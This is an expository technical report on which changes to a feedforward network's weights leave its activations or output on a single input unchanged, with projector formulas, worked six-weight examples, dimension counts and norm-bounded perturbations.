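# Functionally equivalent deep networks: how far the weights can move while preserving a network's activations on a single input

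## What it means for two networks to be the same on one input

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network then turns an input, such as an image or a sentence coded as numbers, into an output. The weights and the input together determine the output, but many different settings of the weights give the same output for a particular input, and some give matching outputs for every input. Researchers call such networks functionally equivalent, though they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

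In its narrowest form, the question is how many other settings of a trained network's weights would produce exactly the same execution trace on a single input. The execution trace is the record of the output and every intermediate value that the network computes from that input.

The broader question is when different weights give the same function on all inputs. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, traces this question to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who raised it in 1990. In 1993, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* described the reorderings and sign flips of weights that leave the function of one common type of network unchanged.

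### The forward pass

The plainest kind of network is the feedforward network, which sends numbers through a fixed sequence of layers and never loops back. Write x for the input, a list of numbers (a vector), and suppose there are M layers. In the notation of Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, the computation runs:

z_0 = x

z_l = σ(W_l z_(l-1)), for l = 1, …, M−1

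output = W_M z_(M-1)

Each W_l is a matrix of weights, and θ stands for all of them together. Layer l multiplies its layer input, the vector z_(l-1), by W_l to get the preactivation W_l z_(l-1). It then applies a fixed function σ to each entry to get the activation z_l, which is the input to the next layer. The last layer does not apply σ, so its output is its preactivation. Row i of W_l holds the incoming weights of neuron i in layer l, and column j holds the outgoing weights of neuron j in the previous layer.

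Without σ, the network's layers would reduce to a single matrix, because a product of matrices is another matrix. The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A preactivation of (3, −1) becomes an activation of (3, 0). ReLU loses information, since a neuron outputs 0 whether its preactivation was −1 or −7.

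Most real networks also add a constant to each preactivation, the bias, so that a layer computes σ(Wz + b). Biases need no separate treatment, because appending a 1 to the layer input z and adding b as a last column of W makes their product Wz + b. For example, a neuron that computes 2z_1 − z_2 + 3 has the weights (2, −1, 3) on the input (z_1, z_2, 1). Evans and Tanner also leave biases out of their formulas, because they say biases do not affect the results. Below, W_l includes the bias column wherever a network has biases, and the appended 1 stays fixed because no weight produces it. Biases therefore count as weights, and a change in a bias can cancel a change in another weight. On the input (2, 1), raising a neuron's first weight by 1 and lowering its bias by 2 leaves its preactivation unchanged.

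### Three ways to agree

Take two weight configurations, θ and θ′, for networks of the same shape. There are three relations between them to keep apart:

- **Same output on x.** Both networks give the same output when they run on x. Nothing is required of the hidden layers.
- **Same activations on x.** When both networks run on x, every z_l agrees, and so does the output. The output needs its own mention, because two networks can agree in every hidden layer and still have different last matrices.
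- **Same output on every input.** The two networks compute the same function. Again the hidden layers may differ.

Agreement here means exact equality of real numbers, without rounding. Two networks with the same activations on x have the same output on x by definition, and so do two networks with the same output on every input. Neither of these stronger conditions implies the other, and a network with six weights is enough to show this.

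Suppose a network has an input with two entries, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and a single output. The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), the second has (1, −1), and the output is the first activation plus twice the second. On x = (2, 1), the preactivations are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 3 + 2 · 1 = 5. The table compares this network with three altered versions on x and on a second input, (1, 2).

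| Hidden neurons' incoming weights | Output weights | Activations on (2, 1) | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped: (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| First neuron shifted: (2, −1) and (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Both neurons replaced: (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |

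Swapping the two neurons, along with their output weights, only changes the order of a sum, so the function is the same on every input. But the activations on x change from (3, 1) to (1, 3), which differ when compared entry by entry. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, concludes from this that hidden activations depend on how a network's weights are written down, not only on its function. The number of possible orderings grows very fast with the number of neurons, and a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

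Scaling has the same effect in a ReLU network. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the output unchanged on every input, because ReLU satisfies σ(ct) = cσ(t) for any positive c. In the example, the activations on x become (9, 1) and the output is still 5. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) describes both operations for layers of any width, with a separate positive factor for each neuron. Since any positive factor works, infinitely many choices of weights compute the same function.

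The shifted network has the opposite problem, since it preserves the activations on x but computes a different function. The change adds (1, −2) to the first neuron's weights, which contributes 1 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 0 on x, so every activation and the output stay the same. On the input (1, 2), the same change contributes 1 − 4 = −3, the first neuron outputs 0, and the network's output drops from 3 to 0. Matching all activations on one input therefore neither implies nor follows from computing the same function.

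On x, the network in the last row of the table matches the original only in its output. It computes 5 as a different sum, 1 + 2 · 2, and its output differs from the original's on other inputs.

Even outside toy networks, matching outputs don't guarantee matching activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They then adjusted the hidden activations for 1,024 of the training images until the activations, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. This experiment preserved only the predicted digit, not the full output, but Braun and colleagues also drastically changed the similarities between hidden activations while leaving the output exactly the same.

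### What papers mean by "functionally equivalent"

Shen calls two networks functionally equivalent when they give the same output on all possible inputs. Deng and colleagues use the same definition, but relative to a stated domain of inputs. If that domain is the single point x, the networks only need to give the same output on x, which is a far weaker condition.

Other papers deliberately loosen the relation. Someone who tries to copy a network by sending it queries will rarely recover it exactly, so *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) adopts a tolerance, under which the copy counts as functionally equivalent if its output lies within ε of the original's on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of a set of inputs. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) points out that relations of this kind need not be transitive. With a tolerance of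 1, an output of 0 matches 0.9, and 0.9 matches 1.8, but 0 does not match 1.8. Exact agreement is transitive, so all three relations above sort weight configurations into non-overlapping classes.

The most confusing usage here is one in which "the function" implicitly means the function on the data at hand. Braun and colleagues' list of changes that preserve a network's function includes any change to the first layer's weights along directions that no training input contains. (A pixel that is black in every training image supplies one such direction.) This is the same kind of change as the shifted neuron, with a whole dataset in place of x. It preserves outputs on the data, but not necessarily on other inputs. When they added noise to the inputs, the networks altered in this way lost accuracy, while the ones altered by rescaling or by adding redundant neurons did not.

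*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives more careful definitions. It describes transformations of the weights instead of pairs of networks, and it separates those that preserve the output on all data from "data-dependent" ones that preserve it on a given batch. Every transformation of the first kind also counts as data-dependent. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, by Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), explicitly constructs data-dependent transformations for batches of more than one input.

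Neither of those definitions mentions hidden layers. The neatest notation for separating outputs from hidden activations comes from Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, which studies how many test inputs, or probes, are needed to determine a function. They write Ψ_final for a network's outputs on its probes and Ψ_all for the values at every layer. If x is the only probe, two configurations have the same output on x when their Ψ_final agree, and the same activations on x when their Ψ_all agree.

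Because the phrase has so many meanings, this report uses three more specific terms. Two weight configurations are *equivalent everywhere* if they give the same output on every possible input. The *output-preserving set* for x contains all configurations that give the same output as the trained network on x, whatever their hidden activations. The *activation-preserving set* for x is the subset of these that also reproduce every hidden activation. The shifted network belongs to both sets, but the swapped network belongs only to the output-preserving set.

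### Null space, rank and two norms

We can describe and measure these sets with a little linear algebra. The weight change ΔW_l is the matrix added to W_l. If we add (1, −2) to the weights of the first hidden neuron in the example and (2, −4) to those of the second, these two vectors are the rows of ΔW_1.

The null space of a matrix A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. The null space of this ΔW_1 consists of all multiples of (2, 1), which include x, so the change has no effect on x. *KUDA* (2026), a method for making language models forget selected knowledge, relies on the same fact, that an update in the null space of a layer's input features does not change the layer's output on those features.

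The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Here the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. Rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of columns, in this case 1 + 1 = 2.

A norm measures the size of a matrix as a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for ΔW_1 is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The two norms are equal for a matrix of rank 1, so ΔW_1 also has spectral norm 5. They differ for matrices of higher rank. For example, the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 but spectral norm 4. The Frobenius norm of a weight change measures how far the weights have moved in total, and the spectral norm measures the most that the change can alter the matrix's output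 for an input of a given length.

### How large is the set?

Adding any multiple t(1, −2) of the earlier shift to the first neuron's weights leaves its preactivation on x at 3. The change has Frobenius norm √5 · |t|, so it can be arbitrarily large without altering the trace on x. On the input (1, 2), however, the output becomes 3 − 3t for every t ≤ 1. With t = −100, the output is 303, compared with 3 for the original network.

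So even with six weights, the activation-preserving set contains a straight line along which the network's output on (1, 2) takes every value from 0 upwards. The weights of a trained network have far more freedom to vary, because a row of weights in one layer may hold thousands of numbers, and one input places at most one equation on them. How large is the activation-preserving set of such a network, and what can an observer learn about a network's weights or function from knowing that it belongs to this set?

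## The exact set of weights that preserves every activation

Linear equations and inequalities exactly describe the activation-preserving set of a feedforward network. Each constrains the weights of a single layer.

The example throughout is a small network whose two hidden ReLU neurons have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), as before. The output weights are now (2, 5), and the input is x = (1, 2). The preactivations are 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1, so the activations are (3, 0) and the output is 2 · 3 + 5 · 0 = 6. The first neuron is on, meaning its activation is positive, and the second is off.

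### One layer

Take layer l by itself and suppose that its input z = z_(l-1) stays the same. Adding ΔW_l to the weights changes the preactivation from W_l z to W_l z + ΔW_l z. The preactivation therefore stays the same exactly when

ΔW_l z = 0.

Each row δ of ΔW_l must separately satisfy δ · z = 0, which means it is perpendicular to the layer input z. This is one linear equation with as many unknowns as z has entries. If z is not the zero vector, the equation removes exactly one degree of freedom from the row, so a neuron with 784 incoming weights has 783 degrees of freedom left.

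In the example, a change (δ_1, δ_2) to the first neuron's weights has to satisfy δ_1 + 2δ_2 = 0, so it is a multiple of (2, −1). Adding ten times this vector, (20, −10), moves the weights from (1, 1) to (21, −9). The preactivation on x is still 21 − 18 = 3, so the later activations don't change.

One formula gives all the allowed changes to a layer:

ΔW_l = A(I − zzᵀ/‖z‖²)

Here A is any matrix of the same shape as W_l, I is the identity matrix, zᵀ is z written as a row, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The matrix zzᵀ/‖z‖² is a projector that keeps the part of a vector along z and removes the rest. Subtracting it from I gives a second projector, which removes the part along z and keeps the rest. For x = (1, 2), where ‖x‖² = 5, the second projector has rows (4/5, −2/5) and (−2/5, 1/5). It turns the row (25, 0) into (20, −10), the change used above.

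The formula gives only allowed changes because zᵀz = ‖z‖², so multiplying the bracket by z gives z − z = 0, whatever A is. It gives all of them because any ΔW_l with ΔW_l z = 0 can be used as A. The subtracted term is then (ΔW_l z)zᵀ/‖z‖² = 0, so the formula returns ΔW_l. Different choices of A can give the same change, because adding a multiple of zᵀ to a row of A has no effect, so each row of ΔW_l has one fewer degree of freedom than the corresponding row of A.

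The same formula is tucked inside a proof by Evans and Tanner, who were after something else: the smallest weight change that produces a chosen change M in a layer's preactivations. If the columns of R are the layer inputs, they write every solution of ΔW R = M as

ΔW = MR† + Q, with QR = 0 and Q = Q(I − RR†).

R† is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. For a single nonzero layer input z, R† is zᵀ/‖z‖². Setting M = 0 leaves only Q, and the expression for Q becomes the projector formula. Evans and Tanner also show that the squared Frobenius norms of MR† and Q add up to that of ΔW. Since Q makes the change larger without affecting the preactivations, they set it to zero in their minimisation, which discards exactly the activation-preserving changes.

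When a gradient descent step uses a single example, the gradient of the loss for layer l has the form gzᵀ, where g lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's preactivations. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of z, so the gradient is perpendicular to every change that the projector formula gives. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) makes the general point that a step computed from one input moves the weights only in directions that change the function at that input. The input to the first layer is always x, so plain gradient descent on x alone only adds multiples of x to the rows of W_1. The components of those rows perpendicular to x keep their random initial values.

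Biases loosen the constraint further. Changing a neuron's ordinary weights by δ and its bias by β preserves its preactivation when β = −δ · z, where z is the layer input. Some β satisfies this for any δ, so a single input x places no restriction on a layer's ordinary weights if its biases can change to compensate.

The projector formula fails only when z = 0, because it would divide by zero. In a network without biases, z is zero if every neuron in the previous layer is off. The layer's preactivations are then zero for any weights, so W_l can take any value.

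### Neurons that are off

The activation-preserving set only requires the activations to stay the same, so keeping every preactivation fixed is sometimes stricter than necessary. The two requirements are equivalent if σ never gives the same result for two different preactivations. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope, has this property, but ordinary ReLU does not. Evans and Tanner used leaky ReLU in an experiment because it is invertible.

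For a ReLU neuron that is on, nothing changes. Its activation equals its preactivation, so its new weights w have to satisfy w · z = a, where a is the old activation. For a neuron that is off, the new weights only have to satisfy

w · z ≤ 0.

The constraint is now an inequality instead of an equation, so it no longer removes a degree of freedom from the weights. In the example, the second neuron's weights can be any (w_1, w_2) whose preactivation, w_1 + 2w_2, is at most 0. The weights (1000, −501) change the preactivation from −1 to −2, but the activation is still 0.

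The weights leaving a neuron that is off are unconstrained, because they multiply an activation of zero and so contribute nothing to the next layer's preactivations. In the example, the second output weight could be 5, −70 or a million. The projector formula already includes this freedom. The output layer's input is (3, 0), so a change (δ_1, δ_2) to its weights must satisfy 3δ_1 + 0δ_2 = 0. This is still one equation on one row, but it forces δ_1 to be zero and leaves δ_2 free. If both inputs were nonzero, the two weights could change together as long as their effects cancelled. Likewise, every first-layer weight that multiplies a zero input entry, such as a black pixel, is free.

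In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) analyze a similar example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. On their single input, one hidden neuron is on and the other is off. The outputs then depend on only four of the eight weights, because the two weights entering the inactive neuron and the two leaving it have no effect while it stays off. Alexandr and Montúfar therefore divide the space of weights into activation regions, each containing all the weight settings that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons on the given inputs. They count a neuron with a preactivation of exactly zero as off, which matches the inequality above.

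### Why the layers separate

So far we have assumed that the layer's input stays the same. This holds at every layer of a deep network if each layer's activation stays the same, because a change to one layer's weights can affect later layers only through that layer's activation.

Let z_l be the activation vector of layer l when the trained network runs on x. For each hidden layer l, let S_l be the set of all matrices W with σ(W z_(l-1)) = z_l. For the last layer, let S_M be the set of all matrices that map z_(M-1) to the original output. A weight configuration belongs to the activation-preserving set exactly when each of its matrices belongs to the set for its layer.

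For one direction of the proof, suppose that the matrix of every layer l belongs to S_l. Layer 1 receives x, so it produces z_1. Layer 2 then receives z_1, as before, so it produces z_2, and so on up to the output. For the other direction, suppose that the new network has the original trace. Then each layer l receives z_(l-1) and produces z_l, which is the condition for its matrix to belong to S_l.

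The activation-preserving set is therefore a product,

S_1 × S_2 × … × S_M,

and the layers are independent of one another. Someone can pick a new matrix for layer 7 without checking what happened to layer 3. Skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, don't spoil the argument, since the added vector also belongs to the trace and stays the same.

The independence comes from preserving every activation, and it disappears when the activations can change. Evans and Tanner, who want to change the output, find an exact minimum for a change in one layer but no closed formula for changes in several layers at once, because altering one layer alters the next layer's input and the unknown matrices multiply each other. They do prove that allowing changes in more layers never increases the total change needed. Even for one layer, they must assume that the later layers are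 locally invertible, so that a target output can be translated back into a target preactivation. Preserving the trace needs no such assumption, because the trace already contains the target for every layer.

The product form also makes it easy to prove that the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Take two matrices W and W′ from S_l and mix them as (1 − t)W + tW′, with t between 0 and 1. Each neuron's preactivation on z_(l-1) is the same mixture of its two old preactivations. If the neuron is on, both old preactivations equal a, so the mixture does too. If it is off, both are at most zero, and so is the mixture. The mixed matrix is therefore in S_l, and using the same t in every layer gives the result for the whole network. Averaging the weights of two networks with the same trace on x therefore always produces a network with that trace.

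The set is also unbounded in any network of practical interest. If a layer's input z has at least two entries, any row of its weights can move any distance perpendicular to z, as the shifted neuron did in the previous section. A neuron that is off can also move any distance in the direction −z. The set is a single point only in a chain where every layer has a single nonzero input and no neuron is off.

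For the six-weight example, the pieces of the product are small enough to list.

| Weights | Original values | Condition | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the first neuron | (1, 1) | w_1 + 2w_2 = 3 | 1 |
| Into the second neuron | (1, −1) | w_1 + 2w_2 ≤ 0 | 2 |
| From the first neuron to the output | 2 | must stay 2 | 0 |
| From the second neuron to the output | 5 | none | 1 |

The set has four dimensions out of six, and five of the six weights can change. For instance, the hidden neurons could have weights (21, −9) and (1000, −501), and the output weights could be (2, −70). On x, this network has preactivations of 3 and −2, activations of (3, 0) and an output of 6.

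A natural definition based on the product would call two networks equivalent at x if each layer's weight change belongs to that layer's set. No definition of exactly this form seems to have been published. The closest in structure is in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), which also works layer by layer for one sample but changes the input instead of the weights. For each layer, it considers the input changes that alter the sample's features at that layer without affecting the network's output. The full set of input changes that preserve the output is the union of these sets over the layers, not a product.

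Harmless changes of this kind may not exist. The paper proves that if a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different results, no nonzero change to its input is harmless. Changing z by δ leaves the preactivation unchanged if Wδ = 0, and for many matrices W the only solution is δ = 0. The example's first layer has such a matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). But changing W by ΔW leaves the preactivation unchanged if ΔW z = 0, and this has nonzero solutions for every z with two or more entries.

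### Preserving only the output

The output-preserving set lets the hidden activations vary, so it has far fewer equations, but they are harder ones. In the example, as long as the second neuron stays off, the output is v_1(w_1 + 2w_2), where v_1 is the first output weight and w_1 and w_2 are the first neuron's incoming weights. Writing a for the preactivation w_1 + 2w_2, the only condition is

v_1 · a = 6.

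The equation a·v_1 = 6 describes a hyperbola. The activation-preserving set contains only the point a = 3, v_1 = 2, while the output-preserving set contains the whole branch where a is positive, because a change in one layer can offset a change in the other. For example, incoming weights of (2, 2) double the preactivation to 6, and an output weight of 1 then keeps the output at 6.

The set is not convex, either. Halfway between the original network and this altered one, the first neuron has incoming weights (1.5, 1.5) and an output weight of 1.5, so its preactivation is 4.5 and the output is 6.75.

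Alexandr and Montúfar prove that, within one activation region, each output is a polynomial in the weights whose degree is the number of layers, and that no weight has an exponent above 1 in any term. Without biases, each term multiplies the weights along one path from an input entry to an output through neurons that are on. For example, if two hidden layers have three and two neurons on, six such paths connect each input entry to each output. The polynomial is linear in the weights of any one layer when the others stay fixed. Within a region, the output-preserving set is therefore flat if only one layer changes, but it curves when several layers change because their weights multiply each other.

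For two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, Braun and colleagues found a formula for every pair of weight matrices that fits a given dataset as well as possible. When the dataset is a single pair of an input x and a nonzero output y, the formula simplifies to

W_1 = √s · qxᵀ/‖x‖ + Γ_2(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

W_2 = √s · uqᵀ/‖q‖² + Γ_3(I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

with s = ‖y‖/‖x‖ and u = y/‖y‖. The matrices Γ_2 and Γ_3 are arbitrary, and h = W_1x is the vector of hidden activations. The terms with Γ_2 and Γ_3 are the projector formula again, once for each layer. The other ingredient is q, which can be any nonzero vector with one entry per hidden neuron. It determines the hidden activations, since h = √s · ‖x‖q, and it appears in both matrices, so changing it changes both layers in a coordinated way. Fixing q gives an activation-preserving set, and letting q vary gives the whole output-preserving set.

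The same is true of any feedforward network. If we group the networks in the output-preserving set by their hidden activations on x, each group is the activation-preserving set of every network in it. The output-preserving set is therefore a union of convex sets, but is usually not convex itself.

In a ReLU network, moving to another piece often gives no new functions, because rescaling can restore the original activations. Suppose a network has the same output as the original on x and the same neurons on, but different hidden activations. For each neuron that is on, we can multiply the incoming weights by the ratio of its original activation to its new one, and divide the outgoing weights by the same ratio. Like the rescaling by 3 in the previous section, this leaves the network's function unchanged on every input. All the hidden activations on x now equal the original ones, so the rescaled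 network belongs to the activation-preserving set. In the altered example, with incoming weights (2, 2) and an output weight of 1, the ratio is 1/2, and the rescaling recovers the original network.

So as long as the same neurons are on, the output-preserving set contains many more weight configurations than the activation-preserving set but no additional functions. Only configurations where a different set of neurons is on can add new functions, because rescaling can't turn an activation of zero into a positive one. The example has many such configurations. If the hidden neurons' weights become (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), both neurons are on, the activations are (0.5, 1), and the output is 2 · 0.5 + 5 · 1 = 6.

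Whether two members of the output-preserving set are equivalent can also depend on the path between them. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) counts two weight configurations as similar if they are joined by a smooth path along which the predictions on chosen datapoints stay identical. It proves that this is an equivalence relation and treats each class as a single "effective" parameter. In a curved set, configurations with the same output can belong to different classes. For example, in a linear network with one hidden neuron and the condition v · a = 6, the pairs a = 2, v = 3 and a = −2, v = −3 both satisfy the condition. But any path between them passes through a = 0, where the output is 0, so they are different effective parameters. Any two members of an activation-preserving set are equivalent in this sense, because every network on the straight line between them has the same trace.

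### Counting dimensions

A network of more ordinary size shows how little one input constrains the weights. Suppose it has 784 input entries (a 28 × 28 image of a digit), two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, ten outputs and no biases. Keeping every preactivation fixed imposes one equation per neuron, assuming no layer's input is all zeros.

| Layer | Weights | Equations | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
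| 784 to 512 | 401,408 | 512 | 400,896 |
| 512 to 512 | 262,144 | 512 | 261,632 |
| 512 to 10 | 5,120 | 10 | 5,110 |
| Total | 668,672 | 1,034 | 667,638 |

Preserving every activation on the input leaves 99.85% of the weight space's dimensions free. The number of equations grows with the number of neurons, but the number of weights grows with the product of neighbouring layer widths, so wider networks have a larger share of free dimensions.

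Preserving activations instead of preactivations leaves the weights even more freedom. If half the neurons in each hidden layer are off on x, their 512 equations become inequalities, which restrict the range of the weights but not the number of dimensions. The remaining 522 equations leave a set with 668,150 dimensions. Many of these dimensions are single weights that can change without any other weight changing. For instance, if 600 of the image's pixels are black, all 307,200 first-layer weights attached to them can take any value.

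Adding biases gives the network 1,034 more weights but does not change the number of equations for its preactivations. The set then has 668,672 dimensions, one for each ordinary weight, as expected if the biases can compensate for any choice of the ordinary weights.

If only the outputs have to match, there are at most ten equations. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* defines the stochastic functional dimension at an input as the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This rank counts the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the output on that input. It equals ten whenever at least one neuron in the last hidden layer is on, because changing the weight from that neuron to one output changes only that output. If all the neurons in that layer have negative preactivations, the rank is zero, because the output is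 zero and stays zero under any small weight change.

*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) uses this rank to find the dimension of the output-preserving set. It defines a batch fiber as a set of weight configurations that share their outputs on a finite set of inputs. For the single input x, this is the output-preserving set. The paper proves that near a configuration where the rank r is stable, the batch fibers are smooth sheets that together fill the space of weights. Each sheet has D − r dimensions, where D is the number of weights, which gives 668,672 − 10 = 668,662 for this network. This result is local and the sheets can bend, whereas the description of the activation-preserving set is exact however far the weights move.

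The difference between 1,034 equations and ten is 1,024, the number of hidden neurons. When all of them are on, each neuron can be rescaled independently, and these 1,024 rescalings account for all the extra dimensions of the output-preserving set near the original weights.

These counts are all for fully connected layers, in which each row of weights is multiplied by only one vector per input. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in an image, so a single image supplies many vectors. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, but a 32 × 32 image has about a thousand positions for it. Evans and Tanner rewrite such a layer as a matrix multiplication in which the second matrix contains all the image patches. They expect this matrix to have full row rank in practice if the patches are varied enough. In that case, any change to a filter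 changes at least one of its preactivations.

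## How far the weights can move when each layer has a limit

The activation-preserving set extends infinitely far, but compression, further training and hardware faults usually move a network's weights only a short way. A layer budget represents this limit by capping the size of the weight change ΔW_l in layer l at ε_l. The activation-preserving set is a product with one factor per layer, so each budget restricts only its own factor, and a change in one layer doesn't reduce how far another layer's weights can move.

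The example is still the network with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), output weights (2, 5), input x = (1, 2) and output 6.

### Limits on the whole matrix

Suppose the budget limits the Frobenius norm of ΔW_l to ε_l. The matrices within this limit form a ball around zero, and the matrices with ΔW_l z = 0 form a flat subspace through the centre of that ball. A flat slice through the centre of a ball has the same radius as the ball. Preserving the activations therefore rules out one direction of change per neuron, but the remaining changes can still have norm ε_l.

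If the first layer of the example can move a distance of at most 1, adding (2, −1)/√5 ≈ (0.894, −0.447) to the first neuron's weights reaches that limit and leaves the preactivation at 3. If every layer has at least two inputs, all the layers can reach their limits ε_1, …, ε_M at once while preserving the activations. The network's weights then move a total distance of √(ε_1² + … + ε_M²), the largest distance possible within the limits.

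A limit on the spectral norm gives the same answer. If u and v are vectors of length 1 and v is perpendicular to z, the matrix ε_l uvᵀ has spectral norm ε_l and sends z to zero. This limit is looser because it caps how much the matrix stretches any vector, but not how many directions it stretches. In a layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 inputs, a preserving change can stretch 4,095 independent directions by a factor of ε_l each, for a Frobenius norm of about 64ε_l.

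### Limits on each weight

A limit can also apply to each weight separately, so that no weight moves by more than ε. The allowed changes to a neuron's weights then form a box instead of a ball, and preserving the activations can restrict how far an individual weight moves.

To preserve the preactivation, the effect of changing weight j has to cancel against the effects of changing the others. The others can contribute at most ε times the sum of their inputs' absolute values, so the change δ_j satisfies

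|δ_j| ≤ ε · min(1, Σ_(k≠j) |z_k| / |z_j|).

The second term matters only when one input is larger than all the others combined. Suppose a neuron has 101 inputs, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. The weight on the large input can move by at most 0.1ε. The other 100 weights can all rise by the full ε, because lowering the weight on the large input by 0.1ε cancels their combined effect of 100ε.

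At most one weight per neuron faces this restriction, since two inputs cannot each exceed the sum of all the others. Preserving the activations also barely reduces the total distance the row can move. The corners of the slice lie on edges of the box, where all but one of the d weights have moved by exactly ε. Some preserving change to the row therefore has length at least ε√(d − 1), compared with ε√d for the longest change in the box.

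Trained networks contain very large activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every transformer (the type of network behind most language models) examined so far, a handful of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports maximum activations of about 2,000 in a small vision transformer, 6,000 in a GPT language model and 15,000 in the image classifier ResNet18.

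Even so, this restriction rarely limits a weight in a wide layer. With 4,096 inputs, if one activation is 1,000 times the average size of the others, its weight can still move by the full ε, because the other 4,095 activations add up to more. At 15,000 times the average, the weight could still move by about 27% of ε. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also finds that the affected coordinates consistently spike together. If two activations are equally large, changes to their weights can cancel each other, so both weights can move by the full ε.

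### Low-rank, sparse and quantised changes

Some methods limit the form of a weight change as well as its size. A low-rank change has the form ΔW = BA, where A has only r rows. If the columns of B are linearly independent, the change preserves the preactivations for a layer input z exactly when Az = 0. This condition consists of r equations instead of one per neuron.

Compression often lowers the rank of W itself. W is written as a sum of rank-one pieces σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with the u_i mutually perpendicular and the v_i mutually perpendicular, and the pieces with the smallest σ_i are dropped. Evans and Tanner analyse this operation in the last layer. It preserves the output on x if and only if the layer input is perpendicular to v_i for every dropped piece, and this is unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

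A sparse change alters only a few weights. Changing a single weight of a neuron preserves its preactivation only if the corresponding input is zero, but two weights can always be changed together without affecting it. If the two weights multiply inputs z_1 and z_2, then for any number t, adding tz_2 to the first weight and subtracting tz_1 from the second changes the preactivation by tz_2z_1 − tz_1z_2 = 0.

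Quantised weights can take only values on a grid, such as the multiples of q. For a typical vector of real numbers z, no grid change δ gives δ · z = 0 exactly, apart from changes to weights that multiply zeros. But some changes come extremely close. If each of d weights either stays the same or rises by one grid step, there are 2^d possible changes, and their effects on the preactivation all lie in an interval of length q Σ|z_k|. Two of the effects must therefore lie within q Σ|z_k|/(2^d − 1) of each other. Subtracting one of these two changes from the other gives a nonzero change of at most one step per weight, with an effect no larger than that gap. For d = 100, the divisor is about 10^30. This proves that such a change exists, but gives no quick way to find it.

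### How much of a random change survives

Take a random weight change whose entries are independent and normally distributed, and use the projector from the previous section to remove the part of each row that lies along z. On average, the squared length of a random row divides equally among any d perpendicular directions. The projection deletes one of them, so it keeps a share of

1 − 1/d

of the squared norm. With two inputs this is half. With 784 inputs it is 99.87%, and with 4,096 it is 99.98%.

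The deleted part has about 1/√d of the random change's norm, where d is the number of inputs. For 4,096 inputs, that is about 1/64, or 1.6%. Deleting this small part makes a random change of any size preserve the preactivations exactly.

Without the correction, the random change typically shifts the layer's preactivations by about ‖ΔW‖_F‖z‖/64. A change of the same Frobenius norm whose rows are all parallel to z shifts them by ‖ΔW‖_F‖z‖, about 64 times as far. Changes of the same size can therefore have no effect, a small effect or a large one, depending only on their direction.

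### The smallest change that alters the output

How small can a change be and still produce a particular new output? For a change in one layer, Evans and Tanner's theorem gives the answer. If the later layers produce the target output when the preactivation of layer N shifts by Δa, the smallest change is the solution formula from the previous section without its preserving part Q. For a single input, this is

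ΔW_N = Δa zᵀ/‖z‖², with norm ‖Δa‖/‖z‖.

This matrix has rank one, and each of its rows is a multiple of z. Doubling the layer input z halves the weight change needed to produce a given change in the output.

Raising the example's output from 6 to 7 through the first layer requires raising the first neuron's preactivation from 3 to 3.5. The smallest change to its weights that does this is 0.5 · (1, 2)/5 = (0.1, 0.2), which has norm 0.224. The change (20, −10) from the previous section is exactly 100 times as large, but it leaves the output at 6.

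The theorem's invertibility assumption requires the derivatives of the later layers at the current preactivation to have full row rank, so that small shifts of the preactivation can move the output in every direction. If the layer is wider than the output, many values of Δa produce the same target output, and the shortest of them gives the smallest weight change. In the example, raising the second neuron's preactivation from −1 to 0.2 also gives an output of 7, but requires a weight change of norm 0.537.

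ReLU satisfies the assumption when the current and target preactivations are all positive, since it then acts as the identity. For pooling, which merges several activations into one, Evans and Tanner substitute a partial inverse. The formula then gives a change that works but may not be the smallest.

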